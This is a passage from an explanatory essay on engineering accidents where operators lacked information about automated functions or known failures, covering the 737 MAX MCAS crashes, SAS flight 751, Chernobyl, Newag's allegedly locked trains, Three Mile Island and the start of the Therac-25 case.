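Boeing issued a bulletin for the flight crew operations manual on 6 November 2018. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to revise the Airplane Flight Manual. According to the NTSB, the revision gave new details of what pilots might experience with a wrong angle-of-attack reading, including a column that grew heavier as the stabilizer repeatedly moved nose-down. The FAA instructed pilots to follow the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure, set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. It added in a note that pilots could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column.

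Neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS. Boeing named it in a separate message to airlines on 10 November and explained that it operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. Whether a pilot saw that message depended on the airline. Fortune's *Lion Air plane crash* (2018) reported that Boeing had sent operators two updates since the accident, with reminders that emergency procedures for such situations already existed.

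The November instructions linked several confusing symptoms to the procedure that would stop the stabilizer, a link neither Lion Air crew had been taught. But pilots who read only the bulletin or the directive still did not know what was moving the stabilizer or that extending the flaps would stop the movement. The FAA had ordered a change to a manual but had not required anyone to practise the procedure in a simulator.

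### Ethiopian 302

The captain of Ethiopian 302 was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees. The captain's stick shaker started, the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed, and a general caution light came on.

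According to the NTSB, after the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot had disengaged, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. About three seconds later the captain trimmed nose-up, but he only partly undid the movement. MCAS acted again about five seconds after he stopped trimming. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS had first acted, and the crew used them.

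The switches worked, since the flight recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands but the stabilizer moved only three times. The pilots still had to pull on the column to keep the aircraft level, and they reported that trimming by hand was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric nose-up inputs, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft dived.

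### Why the crew could not trim by hand

The cutout switches disconnect the pilots' own electric trim as well as the automatic trim. With both off, pilots trim the plane by turning a wheel beside their seats. Cables connect the wheel to a large screw at the tail, which tilts the stabilizer against the force of the air.

That force rises roughly with the square of the speed, so for the same stabilizer and elevator positions it is about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots as at 250. The crew had left the engines close to take-off power, and the aircraft went past 340 knots, its maximum operating speed. Pulling back on the column also made the wheel harder to turn, because the raised elevator put a load on the stabilizer opposite to the direction the pilots needed.

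A crew can reduce this load by briefly letting the column move forward and turning the wheel while the pressure is lower. The nose drops while they do this, so they need height to spare. Using the electric trim before cutting off the motor is much easier. The directive mentioned this option in a note, but a pilot who had never felt the wheel stiffen might well have missed its importance.

The crew of Lion Air 043 faced a milder version of the problem. They used the electric trim between MCAS activations, and could still trim by hand after they switched off the trim motor. The crew of Ethiopian 302 switched off the motor when the aircraft was badly out of trim and accelerating, and so lost electric trim, their easiest way of correcting the stabilizer.

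### What had the Ethiopian crew been told?

Investigators disagreed about whether knowing about MCAS would have let the pilots save the two flights. In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), published almost four years after the crash, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau named a single probable cause, repeated MCAS inputs that made the aircraft unrecoverable, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX* (2022) reports that the lead investigator, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to "disclose early and attentively" the problems with MCAS.

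The US NTSB considered the Ethiopian bureau's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had given the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. The bureau left the NTSB's comments out of the final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. It wanted the report to list the crew's management of the emergency among the causes. It also said that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor and caused the bad reading, and complained that the bureau had omitted its evidence for this.

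French investigators, who had assisted the Ethiopian bureau, responded with BEA's *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023). According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the French and the Americans generally agreed with the Ethiopians about the role of MCAS, but thought that pilot training and performance were also key factors. The magazine found little in the final report to explain why the pilots were not better prepared. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have examined more fully why the crew failed to take meaningful action.

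Both sides had a stake in the findings. The Ethiopian government owned the airline, and the NTSB is an agency of the country that built and certified the aircraft. The Americans were right that Boeing had informed the operators before the crash, but this does not show that any particular pilot had read and understood the information.

The crew's actions are better evidence of what they knew. They discussed the cutout switches and used them, so they probably knew the main instruction. But they did not fully relieve the force on the column first, and someone apparently reconnected the motor against the FAA's instruction. They may have forgotten these details under pressure or never absorbed them. Or they may have remembered the instruction and concluded that they had no other way to raise the nose.

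Pilots who knew about MCAS probably could not have practised this emergency realistically. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected the MAX simulator software so that the simulators would represent different flight conditions properly. Before the second crash, pilots were not generally required to train for an MCAS failure.

### Was the existing checklist enough?

Boeing argued that pilots did not need to identify MCAS because the runaway-stabilizer procedure would stop unwanted stabilizer movement whatever the cause. After Indonesia's preliminary report, the company pointed out in a statement reproduced by aviationnews.eu that the crew of flight 043 had used the procedure, and that the report did not say whether the crew of flight 610 had. Arab News observed that Boeing did not mention the system missing from the manual.

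The argument has some merit. The switches stopped MCAS on both flights whose crews used them, and a general procedure is useful because pilots cannot memorise a separate one for every component. In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing said it had rated the failure as "major" because pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight using the column alone or the trim. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing reasoned, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure.

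Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce the emergency that the three crews faced. The testers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavier. But the testers did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that triggered MCAS, so there was no stick shaker and no warning about airspeed or altitude. When Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016, pilots repeated the assessment in a motion simulator and left the classification unchanged.

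On flight 610, the stick shaker suggested a stall and the airspeed warning led the pilots to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, so both were occupied with other problems while the captain kept correcting the trim. The trim movement also did not look like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise, because it stopped whenever he used his trim switches.

Boeing's assumption about the column was also wrong. KNKT, as quoted by AirInsight, found that after several MCAS movements a pilot could not counter the accumulated trim with the elevator alone. Lion Air's pilots had not reviewed the runaway-stabilizer procedure in their MAX training, so KNKT considered it inappropriate to rely on them to recognise the fault and perform the steps from memory.

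Boeing should have run a test with the full set of alerts after its test pilot responded so slowly in the 2012 simulator session. The crews on the three flights responded differently from one another, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

If crews had really failed to recover as rarely as the "major" rating required, about once in 10,000 times, and the three crews' chances were independent, the probability of at least two failures would have been about

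3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or 3 in 100 million. Three flights are far too few to estimate the real rate, especially as two of them used the same aircraft. They are enough to show that Boeing's assumption was badly wrong.

KNKT found that Boeing's assumptions were "consistent with current industry guidelines" but turned out to be incorrect, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took the loss of two aircraft that complied with the rules as evidence that the rules were flawed. In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX, taking all the accompanying alerts into account, and that the FAA require the same of other manufacturers. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the agency had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB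 Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The recommendations therefore do not establish how well a better-trained crew would have coped.

### What changed before the MAX returned

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. In January 2020, Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training and recommended it for all MAX pilots. The MAX returned to service in late 2020, after what AirInsight summarises as modifications to the aircraft, pilot training and oversight.

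The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020 and required pilots to complete a simulator session before they flew it again. They also had to take a ground course that covered MCAS. In the simulator, pilots saw MCAS operate, dealt with a false angle-of-attack reading during take-off and handled a runaway stabilizer. This gave them practice in recognising the combination of alerts. Each pilot also had to practise moving the stabilizer without the motor, by turning the trim wheel by hand.

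The FAA also required changes to MCAS. The new software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it can no longer move the stabilizer further than the pilot can counteract by pulling back on the column. The angle-of-attack disagreement alert now works on every MAX.

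Other regulators accepted most of this package but added conditions. Canada and the European Union approved the aircraft in January 2021 and also required simulator training. Both allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA's procedures did not include. The captain of flight 043 had told investigators that the noise made communication difficult, and KNKT described an earlier 737 flight on which the crew had pulled the breaker on their own initiative. The European Union also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches. China did not approve the changes until December 2021, and its airlines resumed MAX passenger flights in January 2023.

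### How much would each remedy have helped?

Knowing about MCAS might have been enough to save Lion Air 610. It could have led the captain of the plane's previous flight to report the stabilizer movement more accurately, or given the accident crew a reason to leave the flaps extended or use the cutout switches. None of this was certain, because the previous captain also left the stick shaker out of his report, though he knew about it, and the first officer of flight 610 had trouble with a procedure that was already in the handbook.

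Information alone is less likely to have saved Ethiopian 302. Boeing and the FAA had already described the symptoms and the remedy, and the crew used the cutout switches. A fuller explanation of MCAS might have persuaded them not to reconnect the motor, but it would not have made the trim wheel easier to turn. Practice would probably have helped more, by teaching them to trim out the force on the control column before cutting off the electric trim and to keep their speed down. Even a trained crew, though, would have had only about a minute to do this, close to the ground and with the stick shaker going.

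The redesigned MCAS would not have pushed the nose down on any of the three flights, because their sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, far above the new limit of 5.5 degrees. The pilots would still have had to deal with a stick shaker and unreliable instruments. Telling pilots about the original system could at best have helped them survive its failure. If the FAA's specialists had been told about it before they certified it, they might have questioned why a single sensor was enough to set it off.

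## Where else did operators meet an automated function they had not been told about?

Almost 27 years before Lion Air 610 crashed, a Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS) airliner lost both engines just after take-off, partly because of an automatic function that nobody at the airline knew about. The manufacturer had described the function in manuals that SAS already owned. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power, and its designers had known this since 1983. In Poland, security researchers say they found hidden code that stopped trains from moving after a competitor of the manufacturer serviced them. The manufacturer denies it.

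### SAS flight 751

To reduce noise near airports, many airlines cut engine thrust shortly after take-off. The cut could be so deep that if one engine then failed, the aircraft would begin to descend unless someone restored thrust on the other. McDonnell Douglas built a system, now called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR), into its MD-80 series of twin-engined airliners to restore that thrust without action by the crew. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81 Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 751, OY-KHO*, the agency certified ATR in March 1983, and it then became standard equipment even for airlines that, like SAS, never cut thrust for noise.

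ATR armed automatically during the climb if three conditions were met. The pilots had to have set the flight director, which shows them what pitch to fly, to take-off mode. The aircraft had to be more than 350 feet above the ground, and both engines had to be running below go-around thrust, the setting for abandoning a landing and climbing away.

Once armed, ATR compared the two engines' pressure ratios and the speeds of the fans at the front of the engines. The pressure ratio, which pilots use as a gauge of thrust, is the pressure at an engine's outlet divided by the pressure at its inlet. If the pressure ratios differed by 0.25 or more and the fan speeds differed by 7 per cent or more in the same direction, ATR treated the weaker engine as failed. The autothrottle then pushed both throttle levers forward towards go-around thrust. It had to move both because a single clutch drove them.

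The design was based on the assumption that extra throttle would do no harm to an engine that had already failed. That is reasonable for an engine that has stopped, but not for one that is surging. In a surge, the compressor can no longer hold back the pressure in the combustion section, and air shoots backwards through the engine with a bang. The engine usually recovers if the pilot reduces the throttle far enough, but more throttle makes the surges more violent. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) found that the FAA had not foreseen, when it approved ATR, that a surge could set the system off.

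#### What SAS had in its manuals

The Swedish investigators found no one at SAS who knew about ATR. The airline had not trained its pilots on the system or mentioned it in their operating documents. But unlike MCAS, ATR was in two manuals SAS had. The FAA-approved flight manual described it under "Manual Thrust Cutback Procedures for Noise Abatement", and McDonnell Douglas's operating manual for flight crews did so under a heading about selecting the take-off mode of the flight director and autopilot.

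The manuals already described the system in 1991, but the FAA says that the name "Automatic Thrust Restoration" was added to both of them in 1992, after the accident. Anyone at SAS who looked for a system that restored thrust would have had to find it in a procedure the airline did not use, or in a passage that appeared to be about something else. McDonnell Douglas had even left ATR out of the manual that its own pilots used for test flights before delivery.

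#### What the pilots saw

SAS Flight 751 left Stockholm for Copenhagen on the morning of 27 December 1991 with 129 people on board. The aircraft had stood outside overnight with very cold fuel in its wings, and clear ice had formed on top of them. The airline's ground staff de-iced the aircraft but missed the clear ice. When the wings flexed at take-off, the ice broke away and the rear-mounted engines sucked it in, which bent the tips of the fan blades.

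| Time after the nose began to lift | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | The right engine surges for the first time |
| 26 seconds | ATR switches the autothrottle to go-around thrust |
| 35 seconds | Both throttle levers begin to move forward |
| 43 seconds | The captain pulls the right lever back a little |
| 64 seconds | The left engine begins to surge, which the pilots do not notice |
| 76 seconds | The right engine fails |
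| 78 seconds | The left engine fails |
| 4 minutes 7 seconds | The aircraft hits the ground |

At the first surge, the engines' pressure ratios differed by 0.286 and their fan speeds by 19.4 percentage points, well beyond the differences required to activate ATR. No warning light came on when ATR acted. The crew could have noticed that an abbreviation on the instrument panel had changed, that one button light had gone out and another had come on, or that the levers were creeping forward. But the aircraft was in cloud and shaking so badly that the captain had trouble reading his engine instruments.

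The first officer correctly suspected a compressor stall, another name for a surge, within about ten seconds of the first one. The captain then reduced the throttle, as pilots normally do. He moved the right lever back by about 10 per cent of its full travel, but ATR had already moved it forward by about 7 per cent, so it ended up only 3 per cent below its starting position. The lever began to move forward again as soon as he let go.

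After both engines failed at about 3,200 feet, the crew glided down through the cloud and chose a field near Gottröra. An SAS captain travelling as a passenger came forward to help. The aircraft hit trees, lost most of its right wing and broke into three pieces, but it did not catch fire and everyone survived.

#### How much did ATR matter?

The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation named SAS's inadequate procedures for removing clear ice as the cause of the accident. ATR and the pilots' lack of training in engine surges were contributory causes. Without ATR, the aircraft might well not have crashed. The investigators judged that the left engine would probably not have surged if its thrust had stayed the same, and that the right engine would probably have recovered if its thrust had dropped far enough. The aircraft could then have returned to the airport. They could not establish whether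 the captain's thrust reduction would have been enough if ATR had not undone most of it.

The NTSB, which took part in the investigation because the aircraft was American, disputed part of this. In a letter printed with the Swedish report, it wrote that SAS had received descriptions of ATR when it bought the aircraft and should have known about the system. It suggested that SAS might have lost the information when translating the manuals. It rejected the finding that nobody at SAS knew about ATR. It also rejected the finding that the pilots lacked the training to recognise a surge, because the first officer and two off-duty SAS pilots in the cabin had recognised one. The NTSB wanted the report to list the crew's response among the causes. It believed the emergency checklist would have led them to deactivate ATR.

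The two sides disagreed less about ATR than the letter suggests. The Swedish investigators also thought that SAS should have found the system by carefully studying the manuals, which every operator is obliged to know. The NTSB, however, offered no evidence that anyone at SAS had understood the description. Its point about the checklist is also weaker than it looks, because when investigators tried the procedure in a simulator, reaching the first action took about as long as the engines had taken to destroy themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Training, Deicing and Emergency Checklist Linked in MD-81 Accident Following Clear-ice Ingestion* (1993) notes that pilots did not have to know the response to a surge by heart, and that SAS did not practise it in the simulator.

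A pilot who knew about ATR and expected the throttle levers to move could have disconnected the autothrottle at once with a switch on either lever, without taking the time to go through the checklist. In April 1992 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to warn that a surge could activate ATR. The new procedure for surges during take-off began with disconnecting the autothrottle. McDonnell Douglas wrote to airlines about ATR, and SAS added it to its own manual. The Swedish investigators also wanted airlines that did not reduce thrust to limit noise to be able to turn ATR off.

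SAS is mostly responsible for the gap, because it had the information and was obliged to read it. But McDonnell Douglas made the information easy to miss by describing a standard safety function under the heading of an optional procedure. SAS also failed to pass on a technician's sighting of ice on the wings at about 2 a.m. that night, and it had no rule requiring him to tell the mechanic who took over in the morning.

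### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

A nuclear reactor runs at steady power when each fission leads, on average, to one more. Engineers call any departure from that balance reactivity. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. In an emergency they insert all the rods at once, which is called a scram.

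Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet design called the RBMK, in which cooling water flows through channels in a large block of graphite. When an operator pulled out a control rod, water would have filled the space and absorbed some neutrons in its place. To keep the water out, the designers attached a length of graphite beneath the absorbing part of each rod. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so this gave each rod a stronger effect.

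It also created a fault. With a rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom before the absorbing part had got far into the core. This briefly reduced absorption at the bottom of the reactor and sped up the reaction there, an effect known as positive scram. Full insertion took 18 seconds, or about 0.4 metres a second if the speed was steady, so the graphite would have needed roughly three seconds to clear the lower water.

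The danger depended on the state of the reactor. The effect was small if only a few rods were at the top or power was spread evenly through the core, but it could be large if nearly all the rods were at the top and much of the power was concentrated near the bottom.

A second property of the reactor could then amplify it. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so boiling could raise the reactivity, which would raise the power and boil more water. The design documents stated that extra steam would reduce reactivity, both with fresh fuel and in steady operation. Studies after the accident found this was true only with fresh fuel.

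#### Who knew about the effect?

Specialists measured the effect in 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. A Soviet letter about the tests, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in English, gives the results in units of β, the share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable, and if the reactivity reaches 1β, the power can rise too fast for anyone to stop it. Lowering 24 emergency rods together at Ignalina initially added 0.03β. According to the letter, earlier tests of single rods at Chernobyl's unit 3 and unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, had shown slightly smaller effects.

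An addition of 0.03β is small, which may help explain why the discovery caused so little alarm. But the tests took place on a new reactor during start-up, when its core was in a very different condition from Chernobyl's in April 1986.

The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the discovery and said that the design would change, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group that is usually called INSAG-7. He never made the change. The plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended in the meantime, and planned restrictions on withdrawing rods completely never came into force. Many of those involved apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was forgotten.

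So the plants had received a warning, but it is unclear whether it reached the operators. INSAG-7 found other important gaps in what Chernobyl's operators knew. They did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at the Leningrad RBMK plant, or that withdrawing rods made the reactor more sensitive to steam.

#### What the operators saw

On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, the staff of unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine running down could briefly power the cooling pumps. The test procedure called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts. The power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to 200, and to do that they had to withdraw almost all the rods.

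Operators measured their reserve of control as the equivalent number of rods still in the core, and regulations limited how low it could fall. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants understood that the limits were meant to help them keep power even across the core. They did not know that a reactor below the limit might be impossible to shut down safely.

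They could not easily see the figure either. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a cycle. The reserve was below the limit by 1 a.m., but according to INSAG-7 the operator probably did not know its value during the critical part of the test. At low power, the operators also had little information about conditions inside the core and had to rely largely on experience.

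The operators began the test, and the pumps powered by the turbine started to slow. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40 on the foreman's instructions. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was rising too fast. The next log entry recorded severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom, and the explosion destroyed the reactor.

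The three seconds match the rough estimate of how long the graphite would take to displace the water. That is consistent with positive scram, but the power may already have been rising, so positive scram may not have started the surge.

#### How the blame moved

Soviet officials presented their explanation of the Chernobyl accident to the IAEA in Vienna in August 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that they blamed "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions". They did not mention the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisory group found their account plausible and largely repeated it in its first report, INSAG-1.

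Some analysts outside the Soviet Union who tried to reproduce the accident found that steam alone did not easily account for such a rapid rise in power, and suggested that the rods might also have added reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged this effect at a conference in 1987. Two later Soviet investigations supplied more detail, and in 1992 INSAG-7 revised most of the charges against the operators.

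| What INSAG-1 said of the operators in 1986 | What INSAG-7 concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They let the power fall to 30 megawatts by mistake | Recent reports suggested that no operator error was involved |
| They disabled the emergency core cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
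| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| They ran all eight main pumps at excessive flow | No document forbade using all eight, but some flow rates were above the limits |
| They kept too few rods in the core | They did, and it was more dangerous than anyone had explained to them |

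INSAG-7 called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged" and was most critical of their decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It also argued that, with the rods where the operators had put them, the shutdown would have been too slow even without the design fault. But it gave far more weight to the reactor's design and to a weak regulator, and called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the problem with the rods for so long without correcting it.

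The cause of the surge is still disputed. One explanation is that the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water caused boiling at the bottom of the core, and another is that the shutdown itself caused the surge. According to INSAG-7, the rods were probably a decisive factor, but the answer might never be certain. A reply in Nuclear Engineering International argued that the surge caused the pumps to fail, rather than the reverse, and that only the reactor's designers were to blame. The order of events was less important according to INSAG-7, since any of several weaknesses could have destroyed the reactor.

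After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the rods and made the shutdown faster. They put extra absorbers in the cores to reduce the effect of steam and installed a display of the rod reserve in the control rooms.

The difference that knowledge would have made is harder to judge here than in the SAS case. The operators broke the rule on rods, so another warning in the instructions might not have stopped them. But they believed that breaking it would only make the reactor awkward to control. Had they known that it could turn the emergency shutdown into a hazard, they would have had a much stronger reason to abandon the test. The designers knew this and left the fault in place for three years. They bear most of the responsibility, along with a regulator that lacked the independence and the power to make them act.

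### Newag's trains

The Polish dispute is about whether trains were available for service and who could repair them, and it did not involve an accident. Newag, a Polish manufacturer, builds Impuls electric trains for regional railways. In 2022 one of its customers, the Lower Silesian Railways, sent some of them for a major overhaul to SPS, an independent workshop that had won the contract over Newag. After the overhaul the trains would not move, although their computers indicated that they were ready to go and SPS's mechanics could find nothing wrong.

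SPS hired three security researchers from a Polish group called Dragon Sector: Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz. They extracted the software from the trains' control computers and compared trains that worked with trains that did not. In December 2023 they presented their findings at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. They said they had found code that disabled a train when certain conditions were met, including:

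- the train had stood still for a set period, such as ten days;
- it had spent time at one of several locations whose coordinates were in the software, which matched the workshops of Newag's competitors;
- someone had replaced a particular component with one that had a different serial number.

They also reported that pressing a sequence of buttons in the driver's cab, a sequence found in no manual, could release a train, and that they had found similar code on other railways' trains.

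If they are right, the operator had bought trains with an uncommanded function that neither it nor its drivers could have known about. The drivers and mechanics saw an unexplained breakdown. The list of coordinates is the most damaging part of the findings, because it is hard to think of a technical reason for a train to behave differently at a competitor's workshop.

Newag denies putting such locks in its software. It has accused its competitors of a smear campaign, suggested that someone else tampered with the trains, and argued that interfering with their software could endanger passengers. The researchers reply that they read the software without changing it.

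Newag sued SPS and the three researchers, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and Polish prosecutors began investigating the trains. When the researchers spoke in Hamburg again in December 2024, no court had decided whether Newag had written the code. That may have changed since. Any claim about who was responsible for the gap remains an allegation until a court or an official investigation settles the question.

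### Where the information stopped

The information reached SAS but not its pilots, although nobody had a motive to hide it. A name, an index entry and a direct notice to airlines that the system was standard equipment would probably have been enough to inform them. McDonnell Douglas provided much of this after the crash.

Chernobyl's designers had told the plants about the fault in the rods. The Soviet account in Vienna, which left out the rods, is a better example of withholding. INSAG-7 says that INSAG's first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had described them. The omission came after the accident at unit 4, but engineers elsewhere spent months looking for a cause that Soviet specialists had measured three years earlier.

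Newag allegedly hid a function from its customers deliberately, for commercial gain. If this is true, requiring a more complete manual would have achieved little, because the company would not have voluntarily listed a function it was hiding. Someone outside the company had to read the code. The researchers could do so because they had physical access to the trains and a client with a strong interest in the answer, and their work still led to a lawsuit against them.

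SAS 751 is the clearest case in which knowing about a function could have changed the outcome. The crew had already identified the engine problem and chosen the right kind of response, and the switch that would have stopped ATR was on the levers the captain was holding. The operators at Chernobyl had no such switch, and by the time they pressed the shutdown button, they would probably have had no safe way to stop the reactor quickly even if they had known about the rods.

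## What happens when a manufacturer knows of a failure and other users do not?

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. The operators misread the situation and stopped the emergency cooling too early. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, worked out what they should have done and proposed a rule for operators, but the company never sent it to other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, made the same mistake and badly damaged the core.

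These operators knew about the valve and the cooling system, but not how the equipment had already failed elsewhere. Hospitals using the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had the same problem in 1985 and 1986, when its manufacturer told several of them that the machine could not have caused the injuries they were seeing.

### The memo about Davis-Besse

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with a cushion of steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high. If the valve then fails to close, the reactor loses cooling water through it, and emergency pumps automatically inject more.

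Operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor had. This works as long as the rest of the system is full. But when the valve sticks open, the pressure falls until water elsewhere boils, and the steam can push water up into the pressurizer. The level then rises while the reactor is losing water. At Davis-Besse, the operators saw a high level and stopped injecting water. The level collapsed 20 to 30 minutes later, and they had to restart the pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

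Bert Dunn managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox. Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, a memo to the company's licensing manager, wrote that it had "not supplied sufficient information to reactor operators". If the same thing had happened at full power, in a reactor whose fuel had been in use for longer, he thought it quite possible, perhaps probable, that the core would have been left without water. He recommended that operators stop the high-pressure pumps only in one of two situations:

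- the separate low-pressure pumps had been delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, steadily for about 10 minutes;
- the pressure had returned to its normal operating value, and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than in normal operation.

Water cannot boil at the pressure and temperature in the second condition, so an operator who saw those readings could trust a normal level in the pressurizer. A high level alone would no longer be a reason to stop the pumps.

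Dunn sent the memo on 9 February 1978, with copies to ten other people. It did not leave the company. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the memo had led to no new instructions by the time of the accident 13 months later. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, had both investigated the Davis-Besse incident, but neither told utilities what the operators should have done.

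Others besides Dunn saw the danger. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his analysis reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Utilities did not hear about either warning.

The commission described this as a lack of "closure". People raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but did not reach a decision, and the lessons did not get to those who needed them. It also found that the NRC and the industry had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which automatic equipment has to handle because people are too slow. Small leaks develop slowly and leave more to the operators, but they received much less attention. Some of the people who could have acted on Dunn's memo may therefore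 have thought it unimportant. As the commission described it, people disregarded the warning rather than concealing it, but the operators were no better informed than if it had been concealed.

### The same error at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and water escaped for more than two hours. The inoperative alert on the 737 MAX likewise gave its users a false reason to think that nothing was wrong.

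The emergency pumps started automatically. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and worried that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was without water for long periods. According to the President's Commission, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. Too little radiation escaped to have a detectable effect on physical health, but the commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

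The control room made the situation harder to understand. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed a second valve, the block valve.

Dunn's rule would probably have helped, because it based the decision on readings the operators already had. They could read the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but no instrument showed that the water was boiling at that combination. Under the rule, they would have had to leave the pumps running while the pressure was below normal, whatever the level in the pressurizer. They could have done this without first finding the leak, and without much skill or strength. The crew of Ethiopian 302, by contrast, knew the main instruction but could not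 turn the trim wheel.

The operators might still have reduced the flow. Their training, which the commission considered "greatly deficient", had made them anxious about the pressurizer level. To overcome their habit, the plant would have needed to teach them any new instruction, not just file it.

Other investigators had blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but thought such an accident was bound to happen eventually. An official study in 1974 had estimated how often small leaks would lead to serious damage. From those estimates, the commission concluded that the industry should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years that US plants had already run. Operators could not have learned this from experience at a single plant.

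### Six overdoses at four hospitals

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, made the Therac-25 and sold 11 of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed six overdoses from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information about how AECL managed and tested its software, so they document what the company told hospitals better than its reasons.

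The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. The X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-ray treatment, and magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. In a third position, a mirror and a light helped the technician line up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The danger was that the machine would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

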